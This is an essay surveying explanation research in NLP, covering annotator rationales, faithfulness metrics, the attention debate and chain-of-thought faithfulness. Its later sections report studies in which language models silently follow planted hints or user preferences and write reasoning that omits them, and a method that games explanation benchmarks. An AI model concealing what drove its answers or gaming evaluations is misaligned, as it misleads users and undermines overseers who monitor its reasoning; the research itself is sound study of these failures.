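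Mechanisms come closest to what people usually mean by an explanation, but they are hard to collect. For the e-SNLI pair "Men in green hats appear to be attending a gay pride festival" and "Men are attending a festival", the annotator's explanation was "The men are attending the festival", which repeats the conclusion. Another annotator was given a sentence stating that some bikers were on a stone road, had to explain why they were on it, and wrote that the presence of spectators implied a bike competition.

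### How the question changes the answer

The question "Why does this input have this label?" is too open-ended to get useful answers from most annotators, so researchers ask narrower ones. Zaidan and colleagues asked annotators to mark the "most important words and phrases that would tell someone to see the movie" in positive film reviews, and the words that would tell someone not to see it in negative ones. For a similar task in 2020, Cansu Sen and colleagues told annotators to "Highlight ALL words that reflect this sentiment". Tan points out that the two instructions differ in how much the annotator should mark and in what the marked words should do.

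Suppose a review reads: "Half the audience left early. The script is awful, the songs are awful and the ending is awful." An annotator answering the first question would probably mark the sentence about the audience, which is a good reason to stay away even though it has no obvious sentiment word. She might mark only one of the complaints, since Zaidan and colleagues told annotators they didn't have to mark everything. Under the second instruction, she should mark "awful" all three times and could reasonably skip the audience. Both answers are correct, but they would make quite different answer keys.

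Neither question captures how a reviewer weighs good points against bad ones. A negative review may praise the acting at length, but annotators mark only the passages that support the label.

Chiang and Lee (2022), in *Re-Examining Human Annotations for Interpretable NLP*, tested the effect of wording. They gave crowd workers 100 short film reviews and 100 common-sense questions, together with the correct answers, and varied the instructions for marking important words. Asking for words that "support" the answer rather than words that are "critical for predicting" it made no consistent difference. Sample annotations had more influence, and workers who saw longer samples marked longer passages. Highlights were shortest when workers were told to mark a word only if removing it would make them less confident in the answer. Some methods for explaining models scored better against the highlights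 from one instruction than against those from another. Chiang and Lee did not compare the two film-review questions above, so the size of that difference is unknown.

People also give shorter answers when the question names an alternative label. In *Rather a Nurse than a Physician*, Eberle, Chalkidis and colleagues (2023) had annotators highlight words in 100 short biographies of medical workers. Annotators marked eight words on average when asked why someone was described as, say, a surgeon, but only four when asked why a surgeon rather than a physician. In one surgeon's biography, they marked "medical degree" only for the first question, which makes sense because physicians have medical degrees too. Overall, though, annotators chose similar words for both questions.

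For some labels, the text contains nothing suitable to highlight. *Being Right for Whose Right Reasons?* (2023) gives the example "Where do you find the most amount of leafs?", whose answer is "Forest". No word in the question is evidence for forests in the way that "awful" is evidence of a negative review, so the researchers instead used Chiang and Lee's question about removing words. Similarly, annotators cannot highlight why a comment is free of personal attacks, because that label depends on what the comment leaves out. Wiegreffe and Marasović recommend checking whether highlights can explain a label before collecting them.

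### Can human explanations serve as an answer key?

Tan gives three reasons not to assume that human explanations are ground truth: people can often predict what they cannot explain, they misreport their own mental processes, and their everyday explanations are incomplete. How much each reason matters depends on the task. The festival sentences are an easy case, since almost anyone can see that the second follows from the first.

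Most people find it hard to recognise AI-written text. Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, asked nine people to judge 60 articles, half by human journalists and half by GPT-4o, a language model from 2024. Four of the nine did not use language models for writing. They labelled 57% of the AI articles as AI-written, but also about 52% of the human ones, so they were close to guessing. Yet they rated their confidence at 4 out of 5 on average and wrote a paragraph of reasons for each decision, citing "fancy" words or a neutral tone. The other five, who often used language models for writing, identified 93% of the AI articles and mislabelled only about 4% of the human ones.

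Wilson and Keil (1998), in *The Shadows and Shallows of Explanation*, observe that most drivers can predict that a car will start when they turn the key, but few can explain in any detail why. People also overestimate how much they could explain. In Keil's laboratory, many students were sure they fully understood toilets or bicycle gears, then left out critical causal steps when they had to describe them.

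A gay pride festival is a festival, but a toy gun is not a gun. An annotator who labels both cases correctly may be unable to state the general rule that distinguishes them. That inability does little harm, because a reader can check the label against the two sentences it applies to.

In the study of AI text, the premise applies only to the five experts, since the other four could not predict. Russell and colleagues compiled the experts' explanations into a guidebook and gave it to GPT-4o to test whether the model could then do the experts' job. Across five batches of articles, the guidebook raised the share of AI articles that GPT-4o caught from 71% to 76%, but false positives also rose, from 7% to 9%. The experts' majority vote caught 99% with no false positives. Either the experts left much of their skill out of their explanations, or GPT-4o could not apply what they wrote.

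Wilson and Keil also describe the reverse situation, in which a family may be unable to predict whether a touchy uncle will enjoy a wedding or take offence, yet find his reaction easy to explain afterwards. Annotators are often in this position because they receive the label before they explain it. A fluent explanation is therefore poor evidence that the annotator could have chosen the label. Wiegreffe and Marasović recommend collecting the label and the explanation from the same person where possible, or at least asking whether the annotator agrees with the label.

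In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) describe asking 52 passersby which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. People chose the rightmost pair almost four times as often as the leftmost. None gave its position as a reason, and when asked directly, nearly all denied that position had mattered. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people explain their choices by working out what would plausibly have caused them. Such explanations can still be accurate when the real cause is noticeable and plausible.

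Later work disputes how far this generalises. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) argues that sceptical readings of the stocking experiment are mistaken about what we should expect introspection to reveal. In *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* (2025), Morris, Carlson and colleagues had people make 100 choices between homes that differed in nine respects, such as size and traffic, and then report how much each had influenced their choices. These reports correlated strongly with the weights the researchers inferred from the choices (0.80 and 0.86 on average in two studies). For films the correlation was 0.57. People also described their own choices more accurately than observers who had seen all the choices, which suggests they were not just making inferences from their behaviour.

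For the festival, misreporting hardly matters, because a reason the annotator thought of only after choosing the label can still be correct. It would matter if researchers treated the dataset as a record of human reasoning. Eberle and colleagues warn against this because their annotators were justifying labels they had been given.

Experts who identified AI text seem to have described the cues they used fairly accurately. One, who relied especially on typical AI vocabulary, did worse on articles by Claude, whose typical words were unfamiliar to that expert. Another relied too much on informality as a sign of human writing, and caught only 17% of the articles by o1-pro, a newer OpenAI model. We would expect these mistakes if both experts had described the cues they actually used, though two people are not much evidence.

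*Human heuristics for AI-generated language are flawed* (2022) reports that people guessing whether self-descriptions were written by AI had wrong ideas about AI text. They were 5% more likely to attribute a text to AI if it had grammatical problems, although such texts were 15% less likely to come from AI. Someone who cites bad grammar as the reason for answering "AI" may therefore be describing their own thinking accurately while giving a bad explanation of the label.

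Explanations can leave out steps. The explanation about the race track doesn't say that both sentences describe the same moment, or that a dog cannot be in two places at once, but every reader can fill this in. The explanation "the vocabulary is fancy, so AI wrote this" leaves out the claim that AI uses fancier words than journalists do. That claim is doubtful, and readers who share the annotator's misconception will not notice.

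Harmless omissions can still lead to scoring errors when explanations are used as an answer key. Another annotator might explain the contradiction by writing that a dog cannot be in two places at once. This is as correct as the remark about race tracks, but the two share few words, so a program that scores explanations by word overlap would penalise a model for giving one when the key contained the other.

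Together, the premises show that researchers need some evidence that a set of human explanations is valid before they use it as ground truth, but not that such evidence is impossible to get. Measuring how well annotators predict the labels is an easy first check, and it would have excluded the four people who were guessing about AI text. It works less well for contested labels such as sexism, where people disagree about the right answer. *What Human Rationales Tell Us about Machine Explanations* (Sen, Samory and colleagues) adds that matching human reasons is the wrong test for a system meant to discover patterns that people do not know about.

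Tan accepts that incomplete explanations can be very useful, and teaching is the best example. Zaidan and colleagues let annotators skip passages, and their highlights still made the classifier more accurate. If an annotator marks only one "awful" out of three, the mark still directs the training algorithm to a relevant word. If the same mark were used as an answer key, the other two would count as mistakes if a model highlighted them. This defence covers only explanations that are correct but incomplete. Training a detector on the mistaken belief that bad grammar indicates AI would teach it the wrong pattern.

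### Disagreement about reasons

Researchers who collect several explanations for each input often find that people agree on the label for different reasons. Hong, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Agree, Disagree, Explain*, sorted the explanations in two inference datasets into eight kinds of reasoning, such as pointing out missing information or drawing on background knowledge. They compared four annotators from each dataset. When all four chose the same label, two explanations for it used the same kind of reasoning 76% of the time in one dataset and 62% in the other. Individual annotators also favored different kinds of reasoning. One drew inferences from background knowledge in 54% of explanations and another in only 16%.

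In one of their examples, an author began with hunches about what can go wrong in managing an agency, and about what would count as evidence for or against them. Annotators had to decide how this bears on the statement that the hunches weren't realistic. One chose "neutral" because the text does not reveal whether they were realistic. Another also pointed to missing information but chose "contradiction", writing, "It was not stated that the hunches were unrealistic". A third chose "contradiction" because the author "gave evidence to support the hunches".

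The last two explanations look like mistakes. Missing information is a reason to choose "neutral", and the text mentions only what would count as evidence, without providing any. So some disagreement about reasons is ordinary error, and a researcher who treated every explanation as an equally valid interpretation would keep these too. A majority vote on the label would not remove them either, because three of the four annotators in that dataset chose "contradiction".

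The same person can also give different reasons for the same label when judging a photo rather than its caption. *In the Eye of the Beholder* (Riedler, Orth and colleagues, 2026) used inference pairs whose first sentence had originally been a photo caption. Five annotators judged each pair with the caption and later with the photo itself, explaining their label both times. The researchers then examined 850 before-and-after pairs of explanations from the 170 items on which the pattern of disagreement had changed. Annotators kept both the label and roughly the same reason in 234 cases, and kept the label but gave a different reason in 157. Selecting only these items probably makes such changes look more common than they are.

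Researchers have not settled on what to do with annotators' personal habits. Wiegreffe and Marasović treat them mainly as a risk, because a model can learn the quirks of a few prolific annotators instead of the task. The average e-SNLI worker wrote 860 explanations, and one common-sense dataset contains the irrelevant explanation "rivers flow trough valleys" 529 times, probably from a single person. Wiegreffe and Marasović recommend using many annotators and collecting several explanations for each input. *Human Label Variation as Stable Signal* (2026) instead treats each annotator's way of choosing and explaining labels as something for a model to learn. That would suit a project meant to predict how a particular person will explain a label, but a model that faithfully imitates an annotator will also copy their mistakes.

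## Faithful and plausible explanations of a model

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) calls for researchers to assess the faithfulness and plausibility of explanations separately. An explanation is faithful to the extent that it accurately reflects the process behind the model's output, and plausible to the extent that it convinces people. An explanation can be plausible without being faithful. For example, a model can highlight the same sentence as an annotator and still mislead its user, because that sentence may have had no effect on the output.

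A hypothetical classifier can illustrate how an explanation can be faithful, plausible, both or neither. It returns "negative" if a film review contains the word "awful" or was written by the critic Joan Marsh, and it ignores everything else. It learned the rule about Marsh because she disliked nearly every film in the training data. One review, by another critic, calls a thriller "awful". A second, by Marsh, complains that the jokes in a 94-minute comedy fall flat. The classifier returns "negative" for both.

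| Explanation of the output | Faithful? | Plausible? |
|---|---|---|
| First review: it contains the word "awful" | Yes | Yes |
| Second review: Joan Marsh wrote it | Yes | No |
| Second review: it says that the jokes fall flat | No | Yes |
| Second review: it says that the film lasts 94 minutes | No | No |

Marsh's name is a true explanation of the classifier's output, although it is a poor reason to call a review negative. The developer can tell from it that the classifier will misclassify Marsh's favorable reviews. The remark about the jokes is convincing but false, and a developer who believed it would leave the fault unfixed.

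People who saw only the reviews and the explanations would probably prefer the remark about the jokes, because they could compare each explanation only with their own idea of what makes a review negative. Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that human judgements of an explanation measure its plausibility. Someone who understood the model well enough to check whether an explanation was faithful would not need the explanation. For similar reasons, Jacovi and Goldberg reject scoring explanations against human highlights. They add that explanations must also account for a model's mistakes. If a model labels a rave review negative, annotators' reasons for labelling it positive do not help explain the error.

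Users' success with an explanation is not evidence that it is faithful either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would make better decisions with this system because they would trust the model more when the highlights looked sensible, yet none of the highlights would show how the model reached its answer. Such a system could have scored well on user satisfaction and task performance, two of the measures in DARPA's XAI programme. The programme also tested whether users could predict a system's behaviour, which comes closer to measuring faithfulness.

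How much an explanation's faithfulness matters depends on how people use it. As a possible worst case, Jacovi and Goldberg describe a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with a plausible but unfaithful explanation, and mistakes the explanation for the model's actual reasoning.

### Sufficiency and comprehensiveness

Researchers can test faithfulness without judging how an explanation reads by changing the input and observing the output. DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, a benchmark of seven datasets with human rationales, proposed two measures of this kind. Let m(x) be the probability that a model assigns to its chosen label when it receives the full text x. Let m(r) be the probability it assigns to the same label when it receives only the rationale r, and m(x∖r) the probability when it receives the text without the rationale. Then:

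sufficiency = m(x) − m(r)

comprehensiveness = m(x) − m(x∖r)

Suppose a model gives "negative" a probability of 0.90 for a full review, 0.85 for the highlighted sentences alone, and 0.40 for the review without them. Sufficiency is 0.90 − 0.85 = 0.05, and comprehensiveness is 0.90 − 0.40 = 0.50. Despite its name, a low sufficiency score is good, because the highlighted sentences alone gave nearly the same probability as the full review. A high comprehensiveness score is also good. Without the highlighted sentences, the model would have called the review positive.

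A rationale can score well on one measure and badly on the other. If "awful" appears three times in a review and the rationale includes only one occurrence, that word alone may be enough for a confident prediction, but deleting it will change the prediction little because the other two remain.

The idea behind comprehensiveness comes from research on learning from explanations. Zaidan and colleagues trained their classifier using texts from which they had removed the passages given as the explanation, and DeYoung and colleagues later used the same kind of removal to test explanations.

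Their results include a real example of faithful but implausible explanations. They used several methods to rank the words in film reviews by importance to one neural network. One was LIME, which runs a model on many altered copies of a text and fits a simpler model to the outputs. LIME's ranking agreed with human highlights barely better than a random ranking did (0.280 against 0.259, where 1 is perfect), while attention weights scored 0.417. But LIME had the best comprehensiveness, 0.187 against 0.129 for attention, and was very slightly ahead on sufficiency. LIME may have had an advantage on these two measures because, like them, it works by altering the text.

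The main weakness of both measures is that cutting a text produces an input unlike any the model was trained on. Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens (2025), in *Learning from Sufficient Rationales*, note that cuts often leave incomplete, ungrammatical sentences, on which models behave irregularly. In the invented example, the drop to 0.40 could mean that the model had relied on the missing sentences, or that the gaps themselves disrupted its prediction. Replacing words with a neutral symbol instead of deleting them does not obviously help, since Kamp and colleagues got similar scores either way. They also found that one model, BERT, was on the whole less confident when it received only the human rationales, while the newer ModernBERT was more confident. They suggest treating sufficiency as a measure of how much the surrounding text affects a model's predictions, and found that it was a poor guide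 to which rationales are useful for training.

Deleting random words is a partial control for the damage that any deletion does to the text. In DeYoung and colleagues' tests on film reviews, it lowered the network's confidence by 0.058, much less than the 0.187 from deleting the words LIME selected, so damage to the text probably doesn't explain the whole drop.

A developer could also exploit the weakness deliberately. *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (2023) describes a procedure that detects whether a text has been cut and adjusts the model's confidence accordingly. On a dataset of medical trial reports, it raised the comprehensiveness score of attention-based rationales from 0.13 to 0.61 and that of randomly chosen rationales from 0.05 to 0.65. The procedure changed the model's behaviour only on the cut texts used in the test, and its performance on whole texts stayed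 the same.

### The dispute over attention weights

Attention weights seem to avoid this problem because a network computes them while processing an intact text. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) tested whether these weights explain a network's output. Most of their networks process a text word by word in both directions, so the vector for each word also carries information about the words around it. They list one of their own earlier papers, the 2016 study with Ye Zhang, among those that had presented attention as a way to make models interpretable.

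Their first test compared attention with two other measures of a word's importance: the gradient, which measures how strongly the output responds to a tiny change in the word's input, and the change in the output when they deleted the word. They scored the agreement between rankings on a scale where 0 means no agreement and 1 means a perfect match. For a set of film reviews, attention scored about 0.37 against gradients and 0.30 against deletion. In a simpler network that processed each word separately, the agreement with gradients was about 0.65.

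They then changed the attention weights and left the rest of the network alone. In one test they shuffled the weights among the words 100 times. In another, an algorithm searched for weights as different as possible from the originals that would still leave the output almost unchanged. In a film review containing the phrase "what a waste of time", the network's attention was mostly on "waste", and it gave the review a probability of 0.01 of being positive. The search moved the attention to "was", and the probability stayed at 0.01. Shuffling the weights typically changed the probability by only 0.006.

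The arithmetic of these networks shows how this can happen. If c₁ is the score that the network's last step would give the vector of the first word on its own, and so on, the score for the whole text is:

score = a₁c₁ + a₂c₂ + … + aₙcₙ

The attention weights a₁ to aₙ add up to 1. If every word's vector already contains the gist of the review, the values c₁ to cₙ may all be close to the same number. Their weighted sum will then be close to that number whatever the weights are.

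In the review of the drug comedy, the plot sentence had the largest weight. But if Strout and colleagues' network scored reviews with this formula, the sentence may have contributed little to the "negative" prediction, because its contribution was its weight multiplied by its own score, which could have been close to zero.

Changing the attention did sometimes change the output, for example when a hospital discharge summary indicated that the patient had diabetes, probably because a few words revealed the diagnosis. Jain and Wallace also acknowledged that gradients are not a ground truth, and that one output might have several reasonable explanations.

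Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) replied in *Attention is not not Explanation* that the search for alternative weights had been too easy. It had detached the weights from the part of the network that computes them and found new ones for each review separately. The average review in that dataset has 179 words, so the search could adjust 179 numbers to reproduce a single output. They also argued that attention provides "an explanation; not *the* explanation", so finding a second set of weights does not refute the first.

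They proposed four tests of their own:

- They gave every word the same weight. Two networks that sorted news articles by topic did almost as well as before, so Wiegreffe and Pinter dropped those datasets, on the grounds that "attention is not explanation if you don't need it".
- They retrained the same network from different random starting points to see how much attention varies anyway. For patients without diabetes it varied a great deal, which makes the alternatives that Jain and Wallace found there less impressive.
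- They transferred a trained network's attention weights to a simpler network that processes each word in isolation. On film reviews, this network scored 0.905 out of 1 with the transferred weights, 0.888 when it learned its own, and 0.863 with equal weights.
- They trained a complete second network to match the first one's outputs with different attention. This was possible, but the differences for film reviews were smaller than in the earlier search. When they transferred weights from such a network to the simple one, its score fell to 0.700.

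The transfer test shows that trained attention contains information about which words matter for deciding whether a review is positive. But this information is about the task, so the weights could help a second network without explaining the first network's output. The fourth test addresses more directly whether the weights explain that output, and its result partly supports Jain and Wallace. Wiegreffe and Pinter accepted this and also found the comparison with other importance measures convincing. They concluded that the answer depends on whether one wants a plausible or a faithful explanation.

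*Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) gives another reason for caution. It studied a language model told not to use a particular word. The model's average attention to the forbidden word was 0.011 when it used the word anyway and 0.012 when it did not, so attention did not distinguish failures from successes. Attention can also be trained to look more plausible. In *Regularization, Semi-supervision, and Supervision for a Plausible Attention-Based Explanation*, Nguyen, Mallart and colleagues (2025) added a term to the training objective that made attention weights overlap more with human highlights. This overlap measures plausibility, so it cannot settle the dispute about faithfulness.

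Jacovi and Goldberg expected disputes like this to keep ending with the method judged unfaithful. An explanation has to be simpler than the model, so it loses information, and a critic can always find an input for which it is wrong. They recommended measuring how faithful a method is for a particular task or kind of input, and deciding whether that is good enough for the purpose.

### Predicting what a model will do

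Counterfactual simulatability is a graded measure of this kind. It measures how well an explanation lets a reader predict the model's output on a changed input. The reader, who may be a person or another model, receives the original input, the model's output and the explanation, and then predicts the output for the changed input. Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, score a correct prediction as 1 and a wrong one as 0, and compare it with a prediction made without the explanation:

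benefit = score with the explanation − score without it

The benefit is 1 if the explanation turned a wrong prediction into a correct one, −1 if it did the reverse, and 0 if it made no difference. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) makes the same comparison in two phases, adding the explanation only in the second.

For the refused loan, the changed input could be the same application from a woman who had not moved. A reader who knows only that the program refused the original application might guess that it would refuse this one too. The justification about her budget would support that wrong guess, so its benefit would be 0. An explanation that set out the whole points calculation would let the reader correctly predict an approval, so its benefit would be 1. People taking this test don't have to judge an explanation's faithfulness by reading it, because the program's actual output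 shows whether their predictions were right.

The result depends on the choice of changed inputs. If a model usually answers correctly, a knowledgeable reader can predict its answers without learning anything about it. To make such predictions harder, Hase and Potts had a model generate related questions and kept those on which the reader and the tested model disagreed about the right answer.

Simulatability can show that a self-explanation, a language model's own written account of why it gave an answer, contains information about the model. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026), predictors correctly predicted the behaviour of Qwen 3 32B 71% of the time without its self-explanations and 81% of the time with them, which is about a third fewer errors. The model was mostly classifying records in tables, which may be easier to explain than open-ended requests. *Would this change your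 answer?* (2026) found that even training models to explain themselves did not consistently help when they made mistakes or behaved unusually on open-ended requests.

### Does the answer depend on the explanation?

Language models often write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Unlike highlights, this text can itself affect the answer. Cheah, Siegel and colleagues (2026), in *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*, distinguish two kinds of faithfulness. An explanation has explanatory faithfulness if it reports what drove the answer, and causal faithfulness if the answer depends on the text of the explanation.

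An explanation can have either kind of faithfulness without the other. If a model answers first and then correctly reports that a certain word in the question determined its answer, the report has explanatory faithfulness, but the answer cannot depend on the report because it came first. Conversely, a model may work through a calculation and take its answer from the last line, so that the answer depends on the text, without mentioning that it chose its method because of a hint from the user.

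To test whether a model's explanations are faithful, Cheah and colleagues insert a word or phrase into a question and check whether the answer changes and whether the explanation mentions the insertion. In one of their examples, Jordan stays late to finish a colleague's report. Asked why, a model might answer that Jordan wanted to be helpful. If the question says that Jordan *secretly* stayed late, the answer might change to "to take credit", and a faithful explanation should then mention the secrecy. If the answer does not change, the explanation should not cite the word as a reason. They measure how strongly an insertion's effect on the answer correlates with its mention in the explanation over many questions, so a model gains nothing by mentioning every insertion.

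Researchers test causal faithfulness by altering the chain of thought and checking whether the answer changes. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) removed one sentence at a time from the reasoning that 16 recent models produced when deciding whether film reviews were positive and when solving school mathematics problems. For general-purpose models such as GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus, fewer than 18% of the sentences were necessary for the answer. Models trained by reinforcement learning to reason relied more on their steps.

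The figure is low partly because of redundancy, as in a review that says "awful" three times. If a model used two sentences that make the same point, removing either one changes nothing. The task matters too, since these models can probably classify a short film review without writing anything first. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites evidence that chains of thought tend to be faithful when a model needs them to perform well.

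### Hints that change the answer

Researchers usually measure the faithfulness of a chain of thought by planting a hint in the prompt, a method that Turpin and colleagues made well known in 2023. They found that models such as GPT-3.5 changed their answers because of the hints, then wrote convincing arguments for the new answers without mentioning the hints.

Chua and Evans (2025), in *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, applied the method to reasoning models, which developers train by reinforcement learning to solve problems through a chain of thought. They first asked multiple-choice questions without a hint. In one example, the model correctly chose the Mississippian as the culture once known as the temple-mound builders. They then asked again, adding that a Stanford professor thought the answer was the Hohokam, and kept only the cases in which the model switched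 to the professor's answer. Another model judged whether the chain of thought acknowledged that the professor had influenced the answer, and did not count merely repeating the hint.

One chain of thought passed because it included the remark that the Mississippian seemed to fit best but that "I should respect the professor's choice". In another, the Hohokam were simply said to be associated with temple mounds. A reader who did not know the subject would think this false account was the better explanation.

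The output of DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, described the professor's influence in 59% of the cases in which the model switched its answer. The figure was 7% for DeepSeek-V3, a non-reasoning model built on the same base. The other two reasoning models reached 47% and 68%, and no non-reasoning model exceeded 13%. The figures were much lower for other hints. When a black square marked the suggested answer, DeepSeek-R1's output described the square's influence 25% of the time. When the user asked "Are you sure?", almost no model's output mentioned that the question had changed the answer.

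Chua and Evans suspect that ordinary training rewards plausibility over faithfulness. Developers often train non-reasoning models with a second model that rates the whole response but has no information that a hint changed the answer. This rater may therefore score a tidy argument above a response that admits the hint's influence. When Chua and Evans used GPT-4o as a stand-in for such a rater, it gave higher scores to the responses that hid the hint. They call this evidence indirect because they did not have the raters that developers had used.

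Whether a model acknowledges a hint can depend as much on the kind of hint as on the model. According to *Lie to Me* (2026), an experiment with logic puzzles found that DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged harmful hints 94.6% of the time and helpful ones less than 2%. Hase and Potts found that, without special training, larger models were no more faithful than smaller ones.

*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that the test is too strict because a chain of thought can be faithful without mentioning the hint. But the test considers only cases in which the hint changed the answer, so a reader who doesn't know about the hint will wrongly expect the same answer without it. Every sentence in the explanation may still be true, but omitting the hint makes the explanation less useful for predicting what the model will do.

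A user who sees only the final answer is less likely to learn what influenced it than one who also reads the chain of thought. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examined 10,506 cases in which a misleading hint had influenced one of 12 reasoning models with publicly available weights. In 55.4% of cases, the model acknowledged the hint in its chain of thought but not in its answer. In another 11.8%, it acknowledged the hint in neither. The answer mentioned the hint in only about a third of cases.

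In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (August 2026), Gema, Rajani and colleagues gave 15 open-weight models questions on which people disagree, such as how a county board should vote on resettling Afghan refugees, along with evidence of the user's own views. This evidence was either in the user's message or in material, such as emails or notes, that a software tool had supposedly retrieved. Models often see such evidence now that they work with people's email and files. Among cases where a model took no side without the evidence but followed the user's views with it, the researchers measured how often the chain of thought stated a decision to tailor the answer to those views.

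All 15 models stated this decision less often when the evidence came from a tool than when the same words came in a message. The gap ranged from 8 percentage points for GLM 5.2 to 77 for OLMo 3.1-32B. Models also stated the decision less often when they had to infer the user's views from raw emails or notes instead of reading a summary. All 11 models that took a separate test could identify the user's side more than 80% of the time, so they had not simply missed the user's views. Telling the models that someone would monitor their reasoning changed the gap between tools and messages by at most 7 points.

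The exact rates are uncertain because a second judging model found more disclosure in every model than the first had, though both patterns held. Even so, tests like Chua and Evans's, which put every hint in the conversation, may overestimate how much a model discloses when it works with retrieved documents.

Both these 2026 measurements cover only open-weight models. For the leading closed models, much of the evidence comes from their developers. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (November 2026) found that no leading developer reports a comprehensive set of faithfulness tests. Anthropic and OpenAI publish some results but measure and report faithfulness in different ways. Google DeepMind has studied faithfulness in separate research but does not systematically include such tests in its safety reports on new models.

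## Arguments for separating the two problems and for joining them

A researcher can test whether an explanation of a model is faithful without knowing whether the model's answer was right, and can check an annotator's highlights without running any model. This suggests an argument for keeping the two lines of research apart. It has three premises:

- The two kinds of explanation have different objects. One is about a task and the other is about a model.
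- They have different standards of correctness. An explanation of a label has to be true of the input and its label, while an explanation of a model has to be true of the computation.
- Researchers measure success differently. In learning from explanations, they measure the accuracy of the trained model. In XAI, they measure how well a person understands the model or makes decisions with its help.

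The conclusion is that researchers should not expect methods or data developed for one problem to help with the other.

### The task and the model

The clearest support for the first premise comes from mechanistic interpretability, the study of how neural networks compute their outputs. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, define the field by four conditions on its explanations. An explanation must be about the network itself and not the software around it, which rules out reading a chatbot's chain of thought. It must also refer to things that exist in the network, trace the steps from cause to effect without gaps, and be falsifiable.

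Ayonrinde and Jaburi contrast their field with research that explains a network's results to help with a task, such as medical diagnosis. In their field, the task is secondary. They write that someone who wants to interpret a network that models proteins needs only minimal knowledge of proteins to begin with.

A network that performs a task well has usually learned something about the task. Ayonrinde and Jaburi give the example of a network that learned to label photographs and, in doing so, developed internal detectors for wheels, windows and car bodies. An account of how it recognises cars is also partly an account of what cars look like. Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that the success of such networks would be a miracle if their internal structure did not roughly match structure in the world. They adapt this from a well-known argument in the philosophy of science, that the success of scientific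 theories would be a miracle if the theories were not roughly true.

The argument is weaker for models that succeed by using shortcuts. The hypothetical classifier that labels all of Joan Marsh's reviews negative would do well on reviews like those it trained on, but her name has nothing to do with what makes a review negative. How a model classifies reviews is therefore distinct from what makes a review negative, and how much we can learn about one from an account of the other depends on the model.

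Developers can also make the two overlap on purpose. Strout and colleagues trained one version of their network on people's highlights. For each sentence, this version estimates the probability that the sentence is a rationale, which is a prediction about the task. It then multiplies the sentence's vector by that probability, so the same number is also part of the network's computation.

Even here, the two standards of correctness can conflict. On reviews that both versions of the network misclassified, the version trained on highlights tended to select sentences that supported the wrong label, while the other version selected more sentences that supported the right one. Strout and colleagues thought the sample too small to be conclusive. But suppose the network calls a rave review negative and selects the review's only complaint, about the music. If that sentence misled the network, it correctly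 explains the network's prediction, even though it doesn't support the right label.

The second premise therefore holds even for a model built to use people's reasons. Ayonrinde and Jaburi set a demanding standard for explanations of a model. They call an explanation "explanatorily faithful" to the extent that the intermediate values it predicts match the network's values at each layer. Predicting the outputs is not enough. For example, the explanation that a program multiplies small numbers by repeated addition could predict every output correctly, but it would be false if the program looked up the answers in a table. An annotator's highlight doesn't predict intermediate values, so this standard does not apply to it.

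### Explanations for specialists

Mechanistic explanations also have an audience, made up mostly of specialists. Ayonrinde and Jaburi want explanations detailed enough that a programmer could turn them into running code. DARPA's XAI programme, by contrast, wanted explanations for intelligence analysts and other end users.

Specialists are still an audience, and Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that the best explanation of a network depends on which concepts the reader already has and what the reader wants to do. A rough account may be enough for monitoring a network, but guaranteeing its safety may require a much more precise one.

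A complete record of the calculations that the network performed on an input is always available as an explanation, for any reader. It is entirely true, and Ayonrinde and Jaburi point out that it amounts to a formal proof that this input leads to this output. But they do not consider it a good explanation, because it is neither concise nor illuminating. Any shorter explanation leaves something out, and what to leave out depends on the reader.

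Human assumptions also enter through the researchers' tools. A sparse autoencoder, for example, breaks a network's internal activity into separate features that people can try to name. Researchers who use one assume that only a few features are active at a time and that these add together. They may choose such assumptions because they expect them to be true of networks, or because the results will be easier for people to understand.

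Every explanation of a model has an audience, so XAI researchers have a reason to study how people understand things. They have a much weaker reason to use annotators' highlights, because the audience may differ from the annotators. A specialist in neural networks, for example, can follow explanations that would baffle a film critic, and may have little use for the critic's reasons.

### Do explanations improve decisions?

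The third premise assumes that XAI has its own measure of success. When that measure is the quality of people's decisions, the results so far are modest. *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) combines results from 27 articles on tasks in which people choose among set options. On average, people who received an AI's prediction and an explanation did better than people who had no help (4,589 participants), but only slightly better than people who received the prediction alone (7,706 participants). Studies with a higher risk of bias reported larger gains, so even the small benefit may be an overestimate.

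People may need practice before explanations help them. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, re-analysed 74 studies that compared people working with an AI against the better of the two working alone. When people received explanations but never learned the correct answers, the combination did 0.31 standard deviations worse. When they received both, it did 0.30 better, although the uncertainty range included zero. Only ten of the studies gave people the correct answers, and none directly tested the effect of doing so, so other differences between the studies could explain the result.

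Whether an explanation helps also depends on what the person already knows. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) re-analyses two earlier experiments. Explanations reliably helped people detect deceptive texts, but did little for people judging whether a text was positive or negative, because they gave readers hardly any new information. For example, highlighting the word "awful" in a review may describe the model perfectly without helping someone who can read the review themselves.

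This complicates the third premise. A person choosing a label needs information about the task, and an explanation of a model can improve the choice by providing it. XAI researchers who measure decisions count correct labels, as researchers in learning from explanations do, except that a person chooses the labels instead of a model. Tests of whether people understand a model, such as asking them to predict its outputs, are more distinctive of XAI.

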